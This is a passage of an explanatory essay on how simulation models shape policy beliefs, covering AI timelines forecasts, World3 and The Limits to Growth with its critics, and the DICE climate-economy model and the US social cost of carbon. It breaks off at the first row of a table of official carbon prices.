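# How simple simulation models have shaped policy beliefs, from World3 to AI timelines

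## What a policy simulation is and how it can change beliefs

In January 2026, several newspapers reported a new date for when Daniel Kokotajlo expected superhuman AI. Kokotajlo is the best-known author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), published by his research group, the AI Futures Project, explained that the newspapers had taken the date from the opening display of a forecasting website. At the time, that display used the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland, not Kokotajlo's own.

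A policy simulation is a computer model of a large system, such as the world economy, the climate or an epidemic, that people run to help them decide what to do about that system. The best-known early example is World3, a model of the whole planet that was used to produce the graphs in the 1972 bestseller *The Limits to Growth*. Economists later built models to put a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide, epidemiologists used models to estimate how many people a virus would kill, and in the 2020s AI forecasters began to model when AI would take over AI research. Many of these are toy models, which are deliberately simple and use only a few equations and quantities. This simplicity can be useful because one person can understand all of a small model. But each choice the builder makes also strongly affects the result, and most people see the result without seeing those choices.

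### A colony in a dish

Suppose a dish holds 1,000 bacteria at noon and someone wants to know when it will hold a million. The simplest model has one equation. If the colony doubles every *d* hours, then after *t* hours the number of bacteria is

N(t) = 1,000 × 2^(t/d)

Going from a thousand to a million takes just under ten doublings, so if *d* is one hour, the answer is about ten o'clock that evening.

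The doubling time *d* and the starting count are parameters, numbers that someone feeds into the model. If a slider controls *d* and the curve redraws as the slider moves, the model has become a simulator, a model with an interface that lets a user change the inputs and see the result at once. With a doubling time of 40 minutes, the colony reaches a million at about 6:40 p.m., and with 90 minutes it takes until 3 a.m. Someone chose the default, which is the slider setting and answer shown before a user changes anything.

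The slider cannot change the form of the equation, which makes the colony double forever at a steady pace. If the dish has food for only 800,000 cells, the colony will never reach a million, but the model won't show this at any slider setting. Or suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a pattern called superexponential growth. The colony then reaches a million after six and a half hours. By ten o'clock, when the steadily doubling colony reaches a million, the superexponential equation gives an infinite number of bacteria, so it must break down before then. Choices about which quantities a model contains and what form its equations take are called structural assumptions. Users can change them only if the builder has provided a control. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about how superexponential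 the growth is in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and that this disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions".

Usually nobody knows the parameters exactly. The doubling time *d*, for example, might lie anywhere between 40 and 120 minutes, with every value equally likely. A Monte Carlo simulation runs the model thousands of times, each time with a value of *d* drawn at random from that range. Half of the runs reach a million within 13.3 hours, and the middle 95% take between 7.0 and 19.6 hours. That span is a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the real outcome 95 times in 100.

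It will do so only if the range for *d* and the equation were both right. Thousands of random draws explore only the uncertainty that the builder wrote down. If the dish runs out of food, the result lies outside the interval however many runs the computer makes. Reporting the middle answer as "13 hours and 17 minutes" would be false precision, a result stated more exactly than the knowledge behind it allows. A similar limit applies in climate science, where researchers compare many models of the same planet. The *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, cautions that the spread of results across models does not necessarily give a full estimate of the uncertainty, even when someone has computed a standard deviation from it. A full estimate also requires observations, physical constraints and expert judgement.

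When a model has more than one parameter, a single run with every parameter set to its median can give a result well away from the median of many runs. Suppose that in four dishes out of ten the cells sit idle for ten hours before they start to divide, while in the other six they start at once. The median idle time is then zero, so running the model once with both parameters at their medians gives 13.3 hours, as before. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the median is 17.3 hours. The two results differ by four hours, though both are calculated correctly from the same model and inputs. The AI Futures Project lists these two statistics separately for its own model for this reason.

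### Projections and forecasts

A conditional projection states what would happen if its assumptions held, as in "If the colony doubles every hour and has enough food, it will reach a million at ten o'clock." A forecast states what the speaker expects, all things considered, as in "It will probably take until midnight, because this incubator runs cold." The projection can be wrong only through bad arithmetic, while the forecast can also turn out false because the colony grows faster or slower than expected.

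A modeler's own forecast can differ from the model's output in either direction. In January 2026, Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than lose AI for coding, was about a year and a half later than the output of the model Lifland had helped build. For a more distant milestone, AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually every task, Lifland's date was a year and a half earlier than the model's. Lifland thought the model made the last stretch too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

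Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, traced the distinction between the two terms to demography. P. K. Whelpton, the pioneer of the modern method, called his figures "estimates". When the birth rate rose in the mid-1940s, the official numbers proved badly wrong. The agencies could not stop publishing, because demand was strong, and they could not let the public conclude that the census was as unreliable as the estimates. So they began calling their figures projections, meaning calculations from stated assumptions, which shielded them from blame. Users kept relying on the figures as before, reasoning that a statistical office would hardly have picked assumptions it thought unreasonable. Keyfitz judged that the fiction "served a valuable purpose", since it protected the agencies while still giving the public numbers.

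Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, had been harsher. He argued that no one could rework the agencies' arithmetic, because they stated their assumptions vaguely or left them out, and never supplied enough data. They also published high and low variants without saying whether the truth had a 50% or a 99.9% chance of falling between them, so readers were left with the middle series as the forecast.

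Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts*, called the distinction between projections and forecasts false. They argued that demographers can compute any number of projections and publish only a few because those seem the most likely. This criticism seems right for an office that publishes one middle series without saying what it expects. It is weaker when people publish a run to test a plan, as a bank might examine a recession it does not expect. The IPCC's *Glossary* describes a similar purpose for its scenarios, which it classes as neither predictions nor forecasts but as a way to view the implications of developments and actions. The World Bank's climate portal offers a useful test, under which a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it "most likely".

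Default settings fit awkwardly under that rule. They carry no such label, but a visitor to a website can reasonably suppose that the builders opened with the settings they believed in. The AI Futures Project publishes its builders' forecasts separately, which addresses Ahlburg and Lutz's point for readers who look for those forecasts.

### Four routes from a model to a belief

The most direct way a simulation can change beliefs is by producing a number. Keyfitz thought that numbers had become the rhetoric of the age, as Latin tags were in the sixteenth century. Keyfitz observed that people trust a speaker who uses figures over one who doesn't, including people who would not notice the difference between three million and three billion. Headlines have room for a year or a price but not for the conditions attached to it. PRB, an American population research organisation, similarly complains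 that many users of population projections do not consider the assumptions. A number can also influence people who reject it, through anchoring, in which the first figure people see pulls their later judgments towards it.

A model can instead leave people with a picture of how the world works. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently wrote down a model of predators and prey with two equations and four parameters. It shows the numbers of wolves and moose rising and falling forever with no outside cause. People can forget every figure in the model and still come away thinking that a crash in the moose population may have no outside cause. World3 influenced people largely in this way, through its picture of growth that overshoots and collapses. Such pictures are harder to check than numerical forecasts because they don't predict what will happen by a particular date.

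Letting people change a simulation's inputs persuades them in a different way. Someone who plays with the bacteria model for five minutes will find that doubling the starting count makes the population reach a million only one hour sooner, while lengthening the doubling time from 60 to 90 minutes delays it by five hours. Finding this out themselves may convince them more than reading it in a book. But the result comes from the equation, and it holds for real bacteria only as far as the equation does.

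People have encountered policy simulations in different ways, so findings about one may not apply to another. Readers in 1972 saw printed graphs of World3 runs that the researchers had selected, while users of today's simulators move the sliders themselves. In *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), the columnist Brian Hayes recalled having no way to explore World3 in 1972, adjusting its settings on a desktop computer twenty years later, and finally translating its roughly 150 equations line by line into a program for web browsers. This closer look did not increase Hayes's confidence in the model's predictive power, so working with a model does not always make a person trust it more. Many people still see an interactive model only as a single figure that a journalist has copied from the screen.

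The last route is through institutions. An agency adopts a model or its output as an official tool, and people then use the number because a procedure requires it or because everyone else uses it. A model can therefore shape what people do without persuading any of them that it is right. Keyfitz gave the example of a telephone company that accepts one population figure for the year 2000 and plans its handsets, exchanges and lines around it. Even if the figure proves wrong, the handsets will still match the exchanges. Without a shared figure, separate plans may not fit together. Keyfitz cited William Alonso's report that in some declining regions each locality developed its own industrial park, until the parks had room for several times as many workers as the region could conceivably have.

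### Attention, stated belief and decisions

To say that a model "influenced policy" is to say that events would have gone differently if nobody had built it. No one can observe what would have happened without the model, so the claim is only as strong as the evidence used to estimate it. That evidence differs depending on whether the claim is about what people noticed, what they say they believe, or what they did.

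Attention is the easiest to measure, through copies sold, page visits and news stories. *The Limits to Growth* sold 10 million copies, but according to *American Scientist*, it came out when people were already very worried about the environment, after a decade that had produced *Silent Spring* and *The Population Bomb*. Sales alone don't show whether the book created that worry or benefited from it. To answer that, a historian would want to know how much coverage the subject was getting before publication and how fast that coverage was growing.

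Experiments give the best evidence on whether a simulator changes people's stated beliefs. Researchers randomly assign people to use the simulator or to spend the same time on something else, and question both groups before and after, and again some months later. Without the comparison group, researchers could mistake the effect of that week's news for an effect of the simulator.

Without an experiment, a dated record of someone's forecasts and the reasons for them is some evidence of whether a model changed their beliefs, and Lifland has kept one. In December 2024, Lifland's median year for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or beats top human experts across the board, moved to 2032, partly because early versions of a timelines model gave earlier dates than Lifland had expected. In July 2025 it moved later, to 2033, after corrections to the model and new evidence that AI tools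 could slow programmers down. Intermediate results from a newer model moved it to 2035 that November. This is a fairly clear case of a model changing a belief, though Lifland also built the model and gave high scores on an AI research benchmark as another reason for the 2024 change.

The group's next big change of view went the other way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced on 10 November 2026 that all of them now thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their biggest reason was a report from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, which by their calculation implied that AI was already speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much speedup by November at under 4%. They changed their minds because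 of a result that was very unlikely under their model, so it would be wrong to credit the model with the difference between their beliefs before and after they built it.

When a statute, budget or regulation cites a model's figure, the citation is weaker evidence of the model's influence than it looks, since an official who has already decided can find a model that agrees. It is better to ask whether a different number would have led to a different decision. Researchers can sometimes answer this, for instance where the official figure changed and the rule changed with it, or where two agencies used different values for the same purpose. Accurate forecasts can also fail to influence policy. Keyfitz noted that forecasters had correctly predicted falling school attendance and rising numbers of pensioners, but planners disregarded the available forecasts.

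## Model structure: World3 and The Limits to Growth

World3 grew out of the concerns of the Club of Rome, a private group. It began in April 1968, when Aurelio Peccei, an Italian manager at the carmaker Fiat, gathered thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and officials in Rome. Its members thought that poverty, pollution and population growth were too entangled for governments to handle one at a time, and they wanted a study of how these problems affected each other. According to *Towards The Limits to Growth* (Seefried, 2011), a history of the reception of *The Limits to Growth*, they rejected a first research plan because it was too complex and would take too long.

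The Club of Rome turned to Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an engineer who had invented magnetic-core computer memory before moving to the management school. There he had explained that companies swing between hiring and layoffs because managers react too late or too strongly to changes in sales. In 1970 Forrester attended a Club meeting, sketched a model of the whole world on the flight home, and had a working version, World2, a few weeks later. His former student Dennis Meadows then led the team that built World3, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. The team's book for general readers, *The Limits to Growth*, came out in March 1972.

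Forrester's method, system dynamics, treats a system as a set of vats joined by pipes. The level in a vat changes only through what flows in and what flows out:

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × length of the time step

World3 has feedback because the rates at which its quantities change depend on their current levels. For example, a larger population has more births, which increase the population further.

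*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) uses a model, World3, with five main quantities: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Two loops drive growth. People have children who go on to have children, and factories make goods, some of which are new factories. Other loops slow growth. When food per person falls, the death rate rises, and pollution both shortens lives and reduces harvests. The model has one population for the whole planet, one resource that represents everything from coal to copper, and one long-lived pollutant, and it leaves out countries and prices.

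Only 33 of the model's roughly 150 equations track its stocks and flows. The rest set how strongly one thing affects another, and Hayes, in American Scientist, counted more than 400 constants, including table entries and starting values. For example, life expectancy depends on nutrition, health services, crowding and pollution. The builders multiplied the four effects together and limited the result to between 20 and 80 years. Adding the effects instead might have given very different results whenever one of the four became very bad.

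The team wanted World3 to show only the general pattern, such as a smooth levelling off or an overshoot followed by a collapse. They said it could not give the population of 1993 to within a few percent, and compared it to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will slow, stop and fall, without knowing how high it will go. But in their introduction they wrote that if present trends continued, growth would hit its limits within a hundred years, and "the most probable result" would be a sudden, uncontrollable decline. By the World Bank's test, that phrase brings the statement very close to a prediction, even though it is conditional.

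### Why doubling the resources does not help

The run that became famous, which the team called the standard run, goes from 1900 to 2100 with no change in how people behave. At first capital, food and population all grow. Industrial output uses up the resource stock, and as the stock shrinks, extracting what is left takes more and more capital, leaving less for farms, clinics and new factories. Eventually factories wear out faster than investment replaces them, and the feedback loop that drove industrial growth reverses. Farming depends on industry for tractors and fertiliser, so food production falls too, followed by population.

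The standard run might have set the starting stock of resources too low, so the team doubled it and changed nothing else. Extraction stays cheap for longer, and industry grows larger and gives off more pollution. Pollution builds up in the model because nature removes it slowly, and it does harm only after a delay. The team illustrated this delay with a separate model of the pesticide DDT. If the world had begun phasing out DDT in 1970 and stopped using it in 2000, the amount in fish would have kept rising for more than ten years and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995. Similarly, by the time pollution in World3 starts to kill people and ruin harvests, much more of it is already on the way. The collapse comes a few decades later than in the standard run.

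Stopping population growth alone does not prevent collapse either. In another run in *The Limits to Growth*, the model's builders held population constant after 1975 by setting births equal to deaths. Industrial capital kept growing exponentially until the resources ran out, and industry collapsed. To get a stable world, they had to stop the growth of both population and industrial capital. In the stable run, as Branderhorst (2020) describes it in *Update to Limits to Growth*, people want small families, have perfect birth control, choose to limit industrial output and adopt better technology.

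This follows fairly directly from the model's structure. Two quantities compound, the things that sustain them have fixed limits, and nothing in the model slows the compounding early enough unless the user steps in. Dennis Meadows acknowledged in 2012 that the team had assumed, rather than proved, that physical growth on a finite planet has limits. The simulation added the claim that growth would end in overshoot rather than level off gently. That claim depends on the delays in the model and on how its builders handled technology.

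### The reserve formula

The book also contains a calculation that needs no simulation. Suppose the known reserves of a metal would last *s* years if people went on using it at today's rate, so the stock is *s* times this year's use. If use grows at a rate *r*, the total used after *T* years is this year's use times (e^(rT) − 1)/r. Setting this equal to the stock and solving for *T* gives

years left = ln(1 + r × s) / r

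If a metal has a hundred years' supply at the current rate of use, and use grows by 5% a year, the supply lasts ln(1 + 0.05 × 100) / 0.05, or about 36 years. If the true stock is five times as large, it lasts ln(26) / 0.05, or about 65 years, which is only 29 years longer. Once the stock is large, each further doubling adds about 14 years, the time that use takes to double at 5% growth.

*The Limits to Growth* calculated how long known reserves of various fuels and metals would last. Copper would last 36 years at constant use, 21 years if use kept growing, and 48 years if use kept growing and reserves were five times as large. For chromium, the figures were 420, 95 and 154 years.

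The arithmetic is correct, and it shows why large reserves are less reassuring than they look. But it assumes that use grows at the same rate until the metal runs out. With 2% growth, the hundred-year supply lasts 55 years instead of 36. If use falls by 1% a year, the metal never runs out, because total future use only just equals the stock.

The team knew that real markets would not behave like the formula, and they built a separate model of chromium in which rising costs led people to use less and switch to other metals. Consumption peaked and then declined, and the metal lasted 125 years, or 145 if a discovery doubled the remaining reserves. This more careful model probably affected the book's reputation less than the simple list did. The list showed petroleum lasting 20 years from about 1970 if use kept growing, and for decades critics repeated the claim that the book had predicted resources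 would run out by 1990. Branderhorst calls this plainly false, since the turning points in the World3 runs all come after 2000.

### Technology that improves once or every year

The same formula helps to explain what economists disliked about World3. Under it, a one-time improvement in efficiency, however large, only delays the point when a metal runs out, but continuing improvement can prevent it. If engineers learn once to make each tonne of metal go twice as far, the effect is the same as doubling the stock, and the hundred-year supply lasts 48 years instead of 36. If instead they need 3% less metal each year to make the same goods, demand for the metal grows by about 2% a year and the supply lasts 55 years. If they need 6% less each year, the supply never runs out.

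Users of World3 could make one-time improvements, such as doubling the resources, doubling farm yields, or cutting pollution, but the relationships between the quantities did not keep improving over time. This was deliberate. *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways* (Cassen and Cointe, 2022) explains that the World3 team sorted technologies into those already in use, those feasible but not yet adopted, and those not yet feasible. The team left out the last group because they were uneasy about staking the future on things nobody had invented, with side effects nobody could assess. They also called technological optimism the most dangerous reaction to their findings.

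That rule is reasonable for safety planning but poor for estimating what will probably happen, because it amounts to assuming a century without new inventions. The team used it and still described an outcome as "most probable".

The most thorough criticism was *Models of Doom*, published in 1973 by members of the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, who were the first outsiders to get the technical documentation. As Cassen and Cointe report, the Sussex group found that the model's treatment of capital made overshoot and collapse its typical behaviour, and that the design left no room for people to adapt as conditions changed. When they altered the rate of technological change slightly, the model behaved differently, and in some cases it no longer collapsed. One of them, Marie Jahoda, said the model needed an extra variable, "man". The group suspected that the MIT team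 had left adaptation out because of prior political commitments.

Other critics changed World3's parameters without getting rid of the collapse. Branderhorst notes that when Graham Turner, a researcher in Australia, reran some of these tests, the results were sensitive to small changes, but the simulated world still overshot and collapsed. The two findings are compatible because changing a constant once is different from letting technology improve every year.

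William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later built the best-known model of climate and the economy, attacked Forrester's World2 in 1973. He complained that it had no price system to ration scarce goods or to reward people for discovering new ones, and that none of its relationships came from real data. He plotted birth rates against income for several countries beside a curve taken from World2, and the two looked nothing alike. Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken one equation and held food, crowding and pollution fixed, when in the real data all of them changed together. Running the whole model gave birth rates that roughly resembled the real ones. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the MIT work, recounts the dispute in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018).

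Forrester seems to have won this exchange, and Bardi fairly says the builders used historical data to set their constants. But they didn't estimate the equations statistically, and a better fit for birth rates doesn't answer the complaint about prices and invention.

Nordhaus returned to the subject after the MIT team published an updated book, *Beyond the Limits*, in 1992. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, replaced the 150 equations with a few lines of standard growth theory and asked how fast technology must improve for income per person to keep rising. The answer was

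required improvement = (land share + resource share) × population growth + resource share × depletion rate

The shares measure how much each input contributes to output, and Nordhaus put both at about 10%. With population growing by 1% a year and people using up 0.5% of the remaining resources each year, the required improvement in technology is 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.25% a year. Developed countries had historically managed 1% to 2%. In this model, humanity declines to extinction if technology improves slightly more slowly than the required rate, and living standards rise forever if it improves slightly faster. Nordhaus mocked the runs in which the MIT team doubled one limit or another, comparing them to pulling dead rabbits out of a hat after putting dead bunnies in.

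Nordhaus's equations also contain a structural assumption, that labour and capital can replace resources without limit, so no resource is ever indispensable. Nordhaus acknowledged this and listed four conditions, any one of which would bring stagnation or collapse without the right kind of technological progress. The first two are that the economy cannot do without some natural resource, or cannot do without land. The third is that population rises whenever income does. The fourth is that a pollutant is produced in fixed proportion to output, builds up, and becomes catastrophic above some threshold. Nordhaus concluded that the matter couldn't be settled by theory, and that critics who said collapse was impossible would be going too far.

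The fourth condition is the most troubling, because only progress that cuts pollution per unit of output helps with it, and general productivity growth does not. Nordhaus's example was carbon dioxide, and the paper reports that environmental economists had by then come to expect limits from waste, or from a failure to regulate it, more than from shortages of raw materials. So the doubled-resource run, which ends in pollution, looks like a better warning than the standard run, although neither provides much information about how fast people can clean up.

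Other modelers soon showed how much the results depended on who built the model. Cassen and Cointe describe three large studies from the later 1970s, one by the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina for the International Labour Organisation, one by the economist Wassily Leontief for the United Nations, and one by the OECD, a group of industrialised countries. Each had a different structure and political starting point. The Bariloche team, for example, assumed that the world could meet the needs of poor countries without breaching environmental limits, and asked what kind of society would do so. All three studies found that the world could avoid collapse.

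### Why matching the past proves little

Defenders of World3 have mostly relied on data. In 2008, 2012 and 2014, Turner compared the historical record with three of the 1972 scenarios and found that the world had followed the standard run much more closely than the stabilised run or the run with many technological fixes.

Branderhorst's thesis, which Turner supervised, repeated the exercise with the 2004 version of World3, comparing ten measures, including population, food, industrial output and pollution, with four scenarios. Branderhorst expected the standard run to fit best, but it came third, behind the doubled-resource run, which ends in a pollution collapse, and the run with comprehensive technology, which ends in a moderate decline. The stabilised world fitted worst. Branderhorst could not tell which of the two best-fitting scenarios the world was following, because they separate clearly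 only after 2020. The work was published in a journal in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington.

Branderhorst described the close match with all four scenarios as a testament to the accuracy of World3, but it is better read as a sign that the test was weak. In the example of the metal with 5% growth in use, consumption is identical for the first three and a half decades whether the supply lasts 36 years, 65 years or a thousand. Thirty years of perfect data would match all three curves and give no information about when the metal runs out. World3 is less extreme, since its shrinking stocks begin to matter before they are gone, but its scenarios share the same history and the same early growth. Data from before the peak can therefore show that the model captures growth well, but not that it captures what ends growth. Testing that would require a rival model in which growth continues, and Branderhorst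 only ranked World3 scenarios against each other.

Some of the projected dates have now passed, which allows a harder test. According to Nordhaus, in the baseline run of the 1992 edition food production per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40% over the next three decades, while industrial production per person peaked around 2010 and then shrank by about 4% a year. Neither decline happened. Turner wrote in 2014 that if the world kept to the standard run, the early stages of collapse would come between 2015 and 2025, but world population and output were still growing in 2025. Defenders can correctly answer that the team never claimed to get the timing right, but without dates, nobody can check the claim that growth will end in overshoot at some point before 2100 until late in the century.

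Refitting the model doesn't solve the problem. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to recent data and again got overshoot and collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. This is to be expected, because they changed the parameters but kept the model's structure.

### What the book changed

Seefried puts the book's sales at around 12 million copies, a little more than Hayes reported, in more than thirty languages. Within eighteen months, at least twenty television programmes and fifty conferences had been devoted to it. Dennis Meadows said that 2.5 million copies had sold by the autumn of 1973, so most readers must have come to it later, after the oil crisis had seemed to confirm it.

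Part of the model's appeal was that it ran on a computer. The team had written that a computer could trace the consequences of their assumptions "without error", but accurate arithmetic does not show that the assumptions are right. The Sussex group complained of "computer fetishism". Alan Cottrell, chief scientific adviser to the British government, had already written in 1971 that Forrester's approach was "the most important development of its kind since Keynes' General Theory".

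The economist John Kenneth Galbraith and others had been criticising growth for years before the book appeared, and the main conservative parties in Britain and West Germany had taken up environmental protection in 1970 and 1971. In Seefried's account, the book gave this criticism momentum and scientific credibility. The effect was clearest in West Germany. Erhard Eppler, a leading Social Democrat, enthusiastically took up its arguments, and his party put "quality of life" in the title of its 1972 election manifesto. On the right, Richard von Weizsäcker told the Christian Democrats that growth was not an absolute value.

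But few of these people accepted the book's main recommendation, which was to deliberately end the growth of both population and capital. They turned it into "qualitative growth", which would do less damage and improve life in other ways, and this idea later contributed to "sustainability". Chancellor Willy Brandt thought that zero growth mocked people who lived in poverty. The book persuaded far more people that growth was not always good than that the world economy would collapse within a century unless growth stopped.

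Some of that group founded political parties. In January 1972 the British magazine *The Ecologist* published its *Blueprint for Survival*, apparently after its editors had seen advance copies of the MIT book, and the movement around the *Blueprint* led to the People Party, forerunner of the Green Party. The MIT book also deeply impressed Herbert Gruhl, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, who left his party and helped found the West German Greens.

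Effects on government decisions are harder to find. Edward Heath's British government set up a committee on world trends in response to Forrester's work and the *Blueprint*, a fairly direct case of a model prompting an official act. But the committee worried about population growth in developing countries and Britain's dependence on imported food and raw materials, and its conclusions included no criticism of economic growth. West Germany had set up its environment department in 1969–70, before *The Limits to Growth* was published. During the 1974–75 recession, some Germans began to see environmental policy as a brake on the economy and to associate zero growth with unemployment.

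In the United States, Lerner, Fujikura and colleagues (2016) interviewed eight people with long careers in environmental groups, universities and government for *The Influence of Limits to Growth and Global 2000*. *Global 2000* was a study of the world's population, resources and environment to the end of the century, ordered by President Carter in 1977. Thirteen agencies worked on it, linking forecasting models they already had. It warned in July 1980 that on present trends the world would be more crowded, more polluted and less stable. World3's influence on the study is unclear. Gerald Barney, the study's lead author, recalled that officials had earlier declined to comment on *The Limits to Growth* because the government had no global model of its own, so the book may have helped to create the demand for one. But Gus Speth, who oversaw the study, told Lerner and colleagues that the book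 never figured very prominently in preparing it.

*Global 2000* had little time to shape policy before Ronald Reagan took office and rejected its call for government action, but it did have some influence. Speth founded the World Resources Institute, which briefed members of Congress for years. Richard Frandsen, a long-serving lawyer for the House energy committee, said the report had informed the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. He had never heard of *The Limits to Growth* until the researchers asked about it.

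Lerner and colleagues concluded that both reports raised awareness, especially among environmentalists, but had limited influence on how the United States governed its environment. Eight interviews about events decades earlier are thin evidence, and the researchers say some of the claims are impossible to verify. Still, most interviewees were sympathetic to the reports and had more reason to exaggerate their influence than to play it down. Two interviewees thought the closest Congress had come to responding directly to unsustainable growth was the National Environmental Policy Act, which it passed before *The Limits to Growth* was published.

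## Chosen parameters: climate-economy models and the price of carbon

In 1992, the year he published *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus also published the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model (DICE), which joins growth theory to the climate and is small enough to run in a spreadsheet. DICE is an integrated assessment model, meaning that it links the economy, emissions and the climate in one set of equations. Economists use DICE and similar models mainly to estimate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does.

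Critics of World3 mostly attacked its structure, while arguments over DICE have been more about a few parameters. The United States government has changed some of these with each new president since 2017. Its official price for a tonne of carbon dioxide has been as low as $1 and as high as $190, and it has had no official price since 2025.

### One tonne through DICE

DICE repeats the same steps for each five-year period. The numbers here come from the version that Nordhaus released in 2016. The first step is output, which depends on technology, capital and labour:

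output = technology × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7

Nordhaus set the future paths of technology and population in advance, so most of the economy's growth is an input to the model. Output then produces emissions:

emissions = carbon per dollar of output × (1 − share cut) × output

Carbon emissions per dollar of output fall over time even without a climate policy, again along a path that Nordhaus set. A government can cut emissions further, but the cost rises steeply with the share it cuts, so cutting half of them costs about a sixth as much as cutting them all.

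Carbon dioxide builds up in the air and warms the planet, with a delay while the oceans take up heat. Each doubling of its concentration eventually adds 3.1°C. The damage function turns this warming into money:

share of output lost = 0.00236 × (warming in °C)²

In the model, the world loses 2.1% of its output at 3°C of warming and 8.5% at 6°C. People consume or invest whatever is left after the damage and the cost of cutting emissions. The model then adds up the value of consumption in every period, giving less weight to later periods. To find the best policy, economists use a computer to search for the emission cuts that maximize this total. To find the social cost of carbon, they run the model twice, the second time with one extra tonne of emissions, and value the lost consumption.

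A rough version needs no computer. On the IPCC's best estimate, a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so one tonne warms it by 0.45 trillionths of a degree. Suppose the world is already 2°C warmer and produces $100 trillion a year. By the damage function, the extra tonne then costs 2 × 0.00236 × 2 × 0.45 trillionths of $100 trillion, or about 42 cents a year. If that loss continues forever and grows with the economy at a rate *g*, its value today is

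price of a tonne = yearly damage / (discount rate − g)

With the same physics, the same damage and growth of 2% a year, the price is $42 at a discount rate of 3%, $14 at 5% and $8 at 7%. At a discount rate of 2%, the sum of discounted damage is infinite.

### The discount rate

A discount rate converts future money into present money. At a rate of r, preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $1,000 / (1 + r)^100 today. That is about $138 at 2%, $52 at 3%, $7.60 at 5% and $1.15 at 7%. A government that uses 2% should therefore spend up to 120 times as much to prevent the damage as one that uses 7%.

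Economists usually explain the rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who worked on saving in the 1920s:

discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth

Pure time preference is how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later. Growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. η (eta) is how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

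The best-known dispute over these numbers followed the *Stern Review* (2006), which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government. Stern saw no moral reason to count people less for being born later, so he set pure time preference at 0.1%, to allow only for the chance that humanity dies out. With η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, his rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus wanted a rate that matched the returns people get on investments. He used 1.5% for time preference, 2 for η and about 2% for growth, which gives 5.5%. The $1,000 of damage is worth $249 today at Stern's rate and less than $5 at Nordhaus's. When Nordhaus put Stern's choices into DICE, the best carbon price rose about tenfold, so much of what readers took as a disagreement about climate change was about the discount rate.

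The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, argues for a rate of 7%, higher than Nordhaus's, because that has been the real return on the New York Stock Exchange over two centuries. At 7%, $138 invested instead of spent on cutting emissions would grow to about $120,000 in a century, far more than the $1,000 of damage. But this argument works only if someone really invests the money and keeps it for the people who suffer the damage. Also, shares return 7% partly because they are risky, while cutting emissions may be worth most in the worst futures, which is a reason to use a lower rate.

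### A curve with few points on it

The damage function, like the discount rate, depends partly on the modeler's choices, because nobody has measured what 4°C of warming does to a modern economy. Nordhaus fitted the curve to published estimates, most of them for warming of about 3°C or less, and then added 25% for harms that had no monetary estimate. He made damage rise with the square of the temperature increase because that form is simple.

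In 2012 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed how much this choice matters by adding a second term that stays tiny at first and then grows very fast, set so that 6°C of warming would destroy half of output. At 2°C the two curves give similar losses, 0.9% in DICE and 1.0% in Weitzman's version, but at 6°C the losses are 8.5% and 50%. Economists cannot choose between the curves using data from the warming that people have lived through, just as the data before 2020 were not enough to choose between World3's scenarios.

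DICE also assumes that warming reduces each year's output but barely affects growth. An economy that grows by 2% a year is 7.2 times as large after a century, and after losing 8.5% it is still 6.6 times as large. So the people harmed in a 6°C world are, on average, much richer than people today, and the Ramsey rule gives their losses less weight. In 2015 Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz changed DICE so that warming slowed growth, and the social cost of carbon rose several-fold, to about $220.

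### The official price from 2008 to 2026

US agencies began putting a money value on carbon emissions after a federal appeals court sent back a rule in 2008, partly because the agency responsible had put no value on the climate benefits of lower emissions (Congressional Research Service, 2016). The agencies' values varied, and in 2009 the Obama administration formed the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon to agree on one set. Twelve agencies and White House offices took part in the group, which produced *Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2010).

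The group ran DICE alongside two other models. FUND, built by the economist Richard Tol, estimates damage separately for farming, health, sea-level rise and other sectors in 16 regions, and also counts benefits such as faster crop growth. PAGE, by Chris Hope of Cambridge, draws many of its parameters at random and includes a chance of sudden catastrophe. At a 3% discount rate, DICE gave an average of $28 a tonne, PAGE $30 and FUND $6. The group weighted them equally and got $21. It also published $5 at a rate of 5%, $35 at 2.5%, and $65 for the case in which damage turns out much worse than expected, but most people quoted only the $21.

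The table gives the figure that officials treated as central at each change, except for the first Trump administration, which gave two. The figures are not all in dollars of the same year, so small differences between them mean little.

| Year | President | Price per tonne | Discount rate | Whose damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | $21 (emissions in 2010, 2007 dollars) | 3% | The world's |
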